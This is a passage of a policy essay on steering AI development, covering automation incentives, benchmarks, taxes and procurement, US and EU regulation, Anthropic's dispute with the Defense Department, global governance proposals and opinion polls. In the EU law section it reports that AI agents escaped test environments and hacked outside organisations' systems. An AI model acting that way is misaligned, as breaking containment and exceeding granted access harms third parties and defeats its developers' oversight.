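*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) similarly distinguishes automation, which replaces human labour, from augmentation, which lets people do things they couldn't do before. In the trap, machines have replaced most workers, a few people control the machines, and everyone else is too weak to demand a better deal. Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value than augmentation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of free time and cheap pots, but no modern medicine. This argument is persuasive for machines that only copy existing work, but less so for AI systems that do research, because they can automate scientists' work and also produce new medicines.

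### Costs that the maker doesn't pay

Suppose that a developer has time to build one of two tools:

| Tool | Its maker earns | Effect on others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces workers | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Assists workers | 8 | +3 | 11 |

The developer builds the first tool because it gains 10 from that tool and only 8 from the second, although the second would be worth almost three times as much to society. A tax of just over 2 on the first tool, or a subsidy of just over 2 for the second, would reverse the choice. The government wouldn't have to measure the effects on others exactly, but it would have to be able to tell the two tools apart.

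Lost wages alone don't show that a tool has a negative effect on others. If the bank saves a million dollars in wages and cuts its fees by the same amount, its customers gain what the workers lose. People are worse off overall if the workers can't find jobs that use their abilities, or if their neighbourhood suffers. Brynjolfsson mentions alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse as harms that spread through communities when work disappears.

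The replacement tool could also be the one that produces more overall. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) presents an economic model in which AI that works autonomously produces more overall than AI that can't, but makes incomes from work more unequal. An objection to the replacement tool would then be about who gets the money, and a government might do better to allow the tool and compensate the workers.

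### Taxes and bargaining power

Taxes could also push companies towards automation, even if nobody outside the company were harmed. Suppose a job costs 100 in wages or 110 in software, and taxes add 25% to wages but 5% to software. The company would pay 125 for the worker and 115.50 for the software, so it would choose the software even though the worker costs less before tax. These rates are invented, but Acemoglu and colleagues agree with Brynjolfsson that American taxes fall much more heavily on labour than on equipment and software.

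Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second generates much less tax revenue, because it has no payroll and no employees who pay income tax. This shows why a government might worry about its revenue, but it is weaker evidence that owners prefer automation, since both companies make the same profit. The arithmetic in the previous paragraph is better evidence of an incentive to automate, because there the tax changes which method is cheaper.

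The other cause is bargaining power. Suppose a company's product brings in 100 after other costs, and its skilled workers can demand 40 because nobody else knows how to make it, leaving the owners 60. Software that makes the product less efficiently might reduce the 100 to 90 but let the company pay its workers only 15. The owners would keep 75, so they would install it even though it wasted 10. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which companies aimed automation at tasks whose workers earned more than they could elsewhere.

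Workers' knowledge gives them higher pay and some influence over how a company is run. Brynjolfsson explains this using Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered. No one person can know everything a business needs to know, and a company can't own what is in its employees' heads, so it has to share power with them. Once the knowledge is in a model, the company can own it. A market that works well because knowledge is scattered may therefore lead companies to build machines that gather it in a few places.

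Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI companies have built their businesses around automation, and that many researchers see building machines that outdo people at everything as the field's highest goal. Start-ups often follow because they hope to sell their products to these companies or be bought by them. But an early lead doesn't always last. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, models the move to clean energy and finds that knowledge from dirty technologies can help clean ones catch up without a huge government push. Knowledge could transfer even more easily to tools that assist people, since they often use the same models as tools that replace people.

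How strongly the market favours automation is uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes for their claim that much current effort goes into automation.

### Steering technology or sharing the money

If replacing workers creates enough wealth, society could let it happen and compensate them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) analyses when a government should do this and when it should try to steer the technology instead. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable when the welfare system is less efficient. They would favour innovations that work well alongside labour, help produce labour-intensive goods, and benefit poorly paid workers.

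The better choice can depend on the welfare system. Suppose the replacement tool in the earlier example instead earns its maker 20 and still costs others 6. Its total is then 14, which is 3 more than the assisting tool's 11. Society should prefer the replacement tool if it can pay the losers their 6 and lose less than 3 to administration and other side effects. If it would lose more than that, the assisting tool is better.

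If AI then improves until the replacement tool earns 40, its total is 34, and compensation would have to waste more than 23 to make the assisting tool the better choice. Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result with a formal model. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first and then fall, at which point the government should rely more on redistribution. Steering should also aim increasingly to improve people's lives rather than make their work more productive.

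Relying on compensation is risky because the winners may not pay it. Brynjolfsson compares AI to free trade, which economists supported on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers. Many losers got little, and some turned against trade. Workers would also find it hard to insist on payment once nobody needs their work. This is a good reason to start steering early, while workers can still bargain, but steering can't preserve their bargaining power for long if AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything they do.

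### How benchmarks influence what developers build

Developers also compete for high scores on benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests steer the field towards replacing people. Researchers usually treat a problem as solved once an AI system working alone beats a human. Benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, so a model gets little credit for asking a useful question or admitting that it is unsure.

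Kulveit and colleagues want developers to report how well people do with a model as well as how well it does alone. They propose three levels of testing. Cheap tests of the model alone would screen its basic abilities. Simulated users would then help developers improve how it works with people, and tests with real people would come before the model is put to important uses. Simulations can't replace the tests with real people, because simulated users show too little of people's tiredness, bias and variety.

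The first proposed test uses real software problems from open-source projects. Participants would work alone, at the same time as an AI, or in turns with it. The AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure how many problems each group solved, how good the code was, how long the work took, and whether people accepted the right suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything.

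This would be much more informative than a score for the model alone, and it could detect complementarity. But it wouldn't always favour keeping people involved, since pairs often do worse than the AI alone on tasks with checkable answers. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore also score people's learning, mental effort and sense of control. Somebody would have to decide how much these count against speed and accuracy, which is a choice about what AI is for.

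*UpBench* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Neither idea changes what customers pay for. An employer who wants to cut staff will buy the model that does the work alone, however well it scores when working with a person. Kulveit and colleagues also call for developers to publish records of people working with AI, but a developer could use records of people correcting a model to train one that needs no correction. Better benchmarks would be useful, but they can't do much to offset a strong financial incentive.

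### Can anyone tell the tools apart in advance?

A government that wants to reward tools that assist workers has to recognise them, preferably before companies have spent years building the wrong ones. Acemoglu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that this is hard. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that tells cleaners which product to use on a stain, shows them videos and checks the finished work. They count it as potentially pro-worker because its designers want to give workers more independence. They don't count Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, as pro-worker. Yet they guess that the technology is much the same, and can't predict whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

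An AI tool's effect on workers also depends on how the buyer plans to use it, which an inspector couldn't learn from examining the software. America's patent office introduced an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to a new application. If examiners use the time they save to make deeper comparisons, their expertise becomes more valuable, but if the office just expects them to process more applications per day, the tool only saves labour.

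Even an accurate account of how people will use a tool can't show what will happen to their jobs. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers a year, which could have put pilots out of work, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. If each pilot can carry three times as many passengers, airlines need more pilots only if traffic more than triples. Anyone trying to predict the engine's effect on pilots' jobs would have had to forecast how many people would want to fly.

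General-purpose models make the problem worse, because customers use the same model in both ways. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic in which an automatic classifier counted 52% of the tasks people did with its AI as augmenting them, up from 47% in 2025. A classifier can therefore sort uses roughly after they happen, but its count doesn't measure the effect on employment. A lawyer who drafts contracts with an AI's help counts as augmented, even if she used to pay an assistant to draft them.

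In *WTF is pro worker AI*, a reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition of pro-worker AI is confused. Giving more people a skill makes it less scarce, so it can lower the wages of those who already had it. Teaching people to read did this, yet schools aren't considered anti-worker. The comparison doesn't refute Acemoglu and colleagues, who say only that such technologies have mixed effects, but it shows that a policy could protect experts' wages at the expense of people who want to become experts. Gans would instead start from a particular market failure, much as governments tax pollution because market prices leave out its harm. This is sound advice, and it suits some of the failures described above, such as unequal taxes.

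Mistakes in sorting tools would be costly. Go back to the original example, and suppose officials put a tax T on any tool they think replaces workers, but misjudge a share q of both kinds. On average the developer earns 10 − (1 − q)T from the replacement tool and 8 − qT from the assisting tool. The assisting tool is more profitable only if

T > 2/(1 − 2q)

If officials make no mistakes, any tax above 2 is enough. If they misjudge a quarter of tools, the tax has to exceed 4, and if they misjudge 40%, it has to exceed 10. If they misjudge half or more, no tax works. At a 40% error rate, a tax of 10 would take an average of 4 from the assisting tool, half of what it earns, and many useful tools would never be built.

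### Taxes, prizes, purchases and grants

A good steering policy should therefore depend as little as possible on predicting what each tool will do.

| Instrument | What officials have to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Nothing about particular tools | Makers still don't pay for harm to others |
| A special tax on tools that replace workers | What each tool will do to jobs | Mistakes punish useful tools |
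| Prizes | Which result deserves to win | Buyers may use the winning tool differently |
| Public procurement | What schools, hospitals and offices need | Covers only what the public sector pays for |
| Research grants | Which research looks promising | Small compared with private spending |

Taxing wages and capital equally is the best place to start. It would remove an existing bias without asking officials to choose a technology, so people who want the market to decide should support it too. Brynjolfsson also prefers broad measures such as training and tax incentives to rules about specific technologies, partly because it can be hard in practice to tell which tools assist people. He suggests that it might even be right to tax wages less than capital, since widely shared prosperity benefits everyone.

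Prizes let officials judge a working product instead of a promise. A government could offer money for a tool that helps newly qualified nurses recognise sepsis, and pay only if the nurses also do better afterwards without the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues like this kind of competition, though they doubt American politics would tolerate the many publicly funded failures that come with it in China.

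Procurement may be the most powerful of these instruments in health care and education. Government insurance programmes paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and governments fund 92% of spending on American schools. A public hospital can try a tool on its own wards, see how it affects staff, and cancel the contract if the results are bad, so it depends much less on predicting the effects in advance. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to encourage electronic health records, and within a decade the share of American hospitals that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100%. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but it is weaker evidence that officials can pick technology that makes staff more valuable.

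One Project wants "democratic procurement", in which the public chooses the problems that governments pay developers to solve. This would give people a say in what developers build without a vote on every product. But it would only add new tools, so it wouldn't have stopped the Australian bank from buying its model.

Grants have the least influence on frontier systems. The American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024. In his August 2025 speech, Thierer said that the largest American AI companies were on course to spend $400 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure, more than a hundred times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the companies' money buys buildings and computers rather than research. Acemoglu and colleagues think $3 billion is enough to make a difference, and it could easily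 pay for research on how to design AI that helps people learn, or for the tests that Kulveit and colleagues propose. But it couldn't pay for a rival to the companies' largest models, so company executives would still choose the models that most other tools are built on.

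## Should governments decide?

Governments spend less on AI than the largest companies do, but they have powers that no customer or investor has. They can ban a product, fine its maker or order the maker to withdraw it. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who use these powers, which they can't do to a company's founders.

Most of these powers affect who may use a model, not whether it exists:

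| What a government does | What it decides | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sets conditions before training | Whether the model exists | What developers train in other countries |
| Sets conditions before release | Whether anyone may sell the model | Whether the developer trains it and uses it internally |
| Orders a withdrawal | Whether customers can keep using the model | Whether the developer keeps it |
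| Buys or refuses to buy | What the government itself uses | What everyone else can buy |
| Builds its own model | Whether one more model exists | What companies build |

Conditions that governments set before training have the greatest effect, if anyone can enforce them, but they are the hardest to write. To prevent models that could help someone design a pathogen, for example, a government would have to predict which training runs would produce that ability. It could instead require tests of the finished model before release, but by then a dangerous model would exist and someone could steal it.

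A US order in June 2026 shows how fast a withdrawal can happen. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. Anthropic still had the models after customers lost access.

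Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not check whether the danger justified it. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as wanting a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

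### What European law allows

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

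The EU's AI Act doesn't make developers ask permission before they train a model, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption became important after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law doesn't cover such testing. But Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

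The Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents broke into real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and the companies can argue that they never intended their agents to leave the laboratory. If they are right, the law doesn't apply at the stage when dangerous behaviour often first appears. Exempting research makes sense because most experiments harm nobody outside the laboratory, but that reason no longer holds once an agent has broken into someone else's computers.

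### Two bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the commitment that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

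The standard of proof is the most important of these provisions. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a new model would help someone cause an epidemic within two years. A judge might well find this risk catastrophic but not imminent, and the model would stay on sale. If the developer had to prove that the model was safe, the same tests would keep it off the market. But the June order is a reason not to give officials complete freedom, because a court would have made the Commerce Department show its evidence. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

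Licensing evaluators would address a different problem, which is that a developer that can hire anyone to examine its models has a reason to choose someone lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Licensing wouldn't remove this incentive, but evaluators would have a reason not to approve a bad model if they could lose their licence for doing so.

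### Anthropic and the Defense Department

These laws and bills concern models that a government might want to restrict. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use a model more freely than its developer would allow.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had made a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security work. In the autumn of 2025, the defence department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous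 warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

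Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a legal briefing, describes the designation as the first applied to an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, the official who had written the case against it was still negotiating a contract and told Amodei by email that "we are very close here".

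Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Relevant risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
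| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Washington court held that the government did not have to show bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its opinion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms.

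Much of the case depends on whether Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Anthropic gave the San Francisco court evidence that once the department has installed a model, the company can't change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it. The government didn't rebut this. The Washington majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use old versions forever. It said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

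This is a reasonable concern, but it applies to every developer. The department tests each new version before using it, and those tests might miss a hidden fault in any company's model. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. It argued that Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted the company.

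On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government may also appeal against the San Francisco ruling, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected in August. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks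 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The argument for the government is that voters can dismiss a president but not the head of an AI company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. A supplier that could interrupt a military operation would have power over a war without being accountable to anyone affected by it. A Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to phone the company to get an exception to its restrictions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because a commander under missile attack shouldn't have to wait for a company's permission.

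Amodei accepted that the Defense Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But a government's right to decide how its army fights doesn't oblige every supplier to help. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of its products to stop American prisons using them in executions. States could still have the death penalty but had to find another supplier or method. The department could likewise buy a different model. Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay critical of the industry, recounts how quickly OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI offered their services.

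If only one company could make a good enough model, its refusal to sell would be more like a veto, and a country under attack would have a much stronger case for compelling it to help. The department's own account of the market suggests that more than one company could make such a model in February 2026.

The argument for letting suppliers refuse also depends on what "lawful" means. Suppose an agency buys phone location records from commercial brokers and asks an AI to work out where every resident worships, whom they visit and which protests they attend. Each purchase might be legal, even though no legislature approved such a system. Government lawyers might decide in secret that the whole project was lawful, and the people under surveillance would have no chance to object. A supplier that refuses to help makes this kind of abuse harder.

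Still, nobody elected Anthropic to define mass surveillance. Congress is better placed to define it than the company or the defence secretary, because its members answer to voters and can debate a general rule in public. If Congress expressly authorised the surveillance, Anthropic could no longer say that lawmakers had failed to anticipate it. The company could still reasonably decline the work, as long as the government could get it done elsewhere.

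Punishing a supplier is much harder to justify than refusing to buy from it. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked, and Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court that the government could just not buy the model if it didn't meet its needs (hearing reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Judge Henderson warned that the company's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. A developer that expected such treatment might train its next model without any restrictions the government could dislike, so the government's power to choose suppliers would affect what developers build for everyone.

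A narrower rule could address the military's legitimate concern. Constantin reports that a presidential memo from June requires vendors to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or change a model that soldiers rely on. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, and it doesn't punish a company for its contract terms. But it could delay urgent repairs, so officials would need to approve them quickly.

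European law doesn't settle the dispute. The AI Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European developer refusing military work would have to rely on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to.

### Should governments wait?

Many people outside Anthropic worried about the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also backed Anthropic. He now works for OpenAI, but he had already argued generally against early regulation in a September 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin.

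Ball thinks a democratic government is meant to respond to what citizens want rather than anticipate it. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. His main reason is that nobody yet knows what form the technology and its market will take, and early rules are hard to undo. For example, some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers find ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing, those laws will cover the wrong models. Ball would rather governments regulate companies that spend a lot on research and development, and supervise them continuously, as they do banks.

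He also worries that regulation could concentrate power. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow might destroy open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these models turned out to be the best protection against a few overwhelmingly powerful companies, regulation would have caused the problem it was meant to prevent.

Whether to wait depends on how much harm might happen in the meantime. Let D be the expected harm that an early rule would prevent before a later one could take effect, and L the cost of being stuck with a bad rule. If a rule written now has a probability a of being bad and a rule written later has a lower probability b, acting now is better when

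D > (a − b)L

Suppose waiting two years would reduce the chance of a bad rule from 40% to 20%, and a bad rule would do 10 units of harm. Waiting would then reduce the expected harm from a bad rule by 2 units, so the government should act now only if it expects more than 2 units of harm from having no rule during those two years. If the rule were easy to repeal and a bad one would do only 1 unit of harm, the government should act now if it expects more than 0.2 units of harm from waiting.

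This helps explain Ball's exceptions. He supports early transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which would be useful in almost any future and impose little burden if they proved unnecessary. He also favours early action on well-defined threats such as biological weapons, where D could be very large. He thinks governments are best suited to dealing with unlikely catastrophes, which markets and insurance don't handle efficiently. So his argument is a good one against detailed rules for ordinary products, but it justifies much less delay on the dangers that worry people most. Waiting can also create commitments that are hard to undo, because developers order data centres years in advance and will lobby to keep using them.

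Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, because newer models had impressed him. Under SB 53, developers write their own safety standards and can amend them, provided they act in good faith and are open about their approach. Dispatches alleges that OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, even though OpenAI's own test report showed that a safeguard fell short of the company's standard for internal use. The group PauseAI wanted California's attorney general to investigate. If the allegation is correct, transparency let outsiders notice the problem but didn't stop the release.

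### Capture, expertise and speed

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of its regulators. Anthropic's draft bill shows one way this could begin, since a company that helps write a law can choose a standard it expects to meet. Ball worries more about other industries. He expects therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions to use AI rules to protect their jobs, and cites laws that block AI mental health services. A regulator could be strict about AI therapists because human therapists are well organised, and lenient about a dangerous frontier model because its developer is rich.

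The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a reason to limit what it may consider and to publish its decisions, but not a good reason to let companies decide alone. That would give them the final say without their having to capture anyone. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that if people give up on democratic regulation, the likely alternative is private governance, such as the board Facebook set up to review its content decisions.

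Government officials can also misunderstand the technology. The Defense Department's memo against Anthropic warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", but according to the evidence in San Francisco, an installed model does not change unless someone replaces it. The department had people who could test Claude properly, and one of its agencies had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of checks. But the four-page memo didn't explain why the tests weren't enough. Such gaps would be easier to notice if officials had to publish their technical reasons.

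Some parts of government are also too slow. The EU postponed its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, while the Commerce Department took two models away from their users overnight. Legislatures are slow partly because they debate and hear objections. Executives can act quickly because they skip much of this, which also makes their power easier to abuse. A legislature can combine some of the speed with some of the scrutiny by passing a law in advance that specifies what officials may do in an emergency, how long they may do it, and who reviews it afterwards.

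The Knight Institute essay raises a less familiar difficulty, that AI systems influence what people read and believe and so may change what voters want from regulation. If millions of people ask a chatbot whether the government should restrict chatbots, its developer has some influence over the answer. Newspaper owners have long had similar influence, and people still pass laws those owners dislike. But a few AI companies could reach far more people and tailor advice to each of them. That is a reason to set the basic rules before people depend on these systems even more.

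### Could several democracies share control?

A capable regulator might still serve a bad government, so Amodei wants several elected governments to oversee AI jointly. Lovely reports that when CBS asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He then retreated slightly from handing it over.

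Suppose that each of three governments has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse a powerful AI system, and that these chances are independent. If one government controls the system, the risk of misuse is 10%. If any two must agree before anyone can use it, the risk falls to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three must agree, it falls to 0.1%. Real governments aren't independent, because the same political movement can win elections in several countries at once, so sharing control would reduce the risk by less than this.

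Requiring unanimous agreement to stop a system works badly. If three governments each have an independent 80% chance of recognising that a model is dangerous, the chance that all three do is only about 51%. A sensible agreement would therefore require approval from several governments for the most dangerous uses but let any one of them order a temporary halt. This would cause more false alarms, and a government might halt a model to help its own companies.

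Lovely thinks Amodei would never fully subordinate himself to any government or group of governments. Amodei's dispute with the Defense Department doesn't show this, since Anthropic offered to help the department switch to another supplier and challenged the designation in court. But the arrangement Amodei proposes will take years to negotiate, and developers will remain in charge until then. His proposal would be more convincing if Anthropic said which decisions it would let such a body make today.

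### Who speaks for people outside these countries?

When the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, developers in India lost access to them overnight. They had no vote in the United States, and no American official had to hear their objections. Joint control by a few rich democracies would leave these developers in the same position. The call-centre workers in Manila would be no better off unless the Philippines shared that control.

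Three proposals in November 2026 would involve more countries:

| Proposal | Who would take part | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies so far | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | All countries | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight |
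| Manchester Compact, 30 November | The G20, under Britain's presidency in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use |

The Paris Call is the only one that anyone has signed. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies that its promises are meant to restrain outnumber the countries that have signed it and might hold them to account. Shared alerts would still be useful if a fault in one company's model were likely to appear in another's.

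Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). A G20 agreement would cover most of the countries that build frontier models, because the group includes the United States, China and India. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). This could make British law easier to fit with other countries' laws, but it also lets Britain postpone binding its own developers until much less willing governments agree.

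*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, November 2026) reports the most inclusive proposal, made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The Philippines would have a voice in any negotiation among all UN members. But the General Assembly gives each state one vote, so India's 1.4 billion people have the same formal weight as Tuvalu's roughly 10,000. Some members are dictatorships, whose citizens didn't choose the people who speak for them. Guterres's one-year deadline also leaves very little time for so many governments to agree on anything binding.

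In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that people often judge AI governance by its outcomes and neglect how decisions are made. They argue that global AI governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and conclude that much existing governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. The Paris Call would have difficulty meeting this standard, because companies helped make promises on matters affecting billions of people who authorised neither the companies nor most of the governments involved.

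A defender of the Paris Call could reply that voluntary promises don't rule anyone, so they need less authorisation than laws do. This is fair while the promises stay voluntary, but governments often turn such promises into law, and by then the people who were absent will find it harder to change them. A worldwide treaty that prevented an engineered pandemic would also be worth having even if undemocratic governments had negotiated it, because most people would care more about having the treaty in time to save their lives than about being properly consulted.

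That defence is weaker for decisions about who gets access to a model or who pays for lost jobs, because there is usually time to hear from the people affected. States that host developers could agree to warn other countries before cutting off a model that hospitals or businesses there depend on, except in emergencies. They could also let foreign governments and unions present evidence to their regulators before a release. The workers in Manila would still have no vote on the model, but a regulator would have to hear their case before deciding.

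## What happens when the public is asked?

A poll is the quickest way for a government to find out what people want from AI. Companies and governments have also tried slower methods, in which ordinary people proposed rules for a chatbot or spent days with experts before making recommendations. In nearly every case, the organisers chose the question and were free to ignore the answer.

### Polls on AI in general

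More Americans are negative about AI than positive, however pollsters ask the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. Polls that anyone can sign up for are much less reliable. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% did.

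Wording makes a big difference even in good surveys. The table shows four of the five, with some figures from Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Pollster, 2026 | Adults | Choice | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
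| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited, or both equally | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | Bad, good or equally mixed effects on the country over ten years | 39% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, and much of the difference probably comes from whether a poll offered a middle option. When Pew offered one, 37% took it, whereas 99% of the people Ipsos asked picked a side. The questions also measure different attitudes, since someone can think AI is good for society without being excited about it. Quoted alone, the Pew poll could suggest that the public hates AI, and the Ipsos poll that it is divided.

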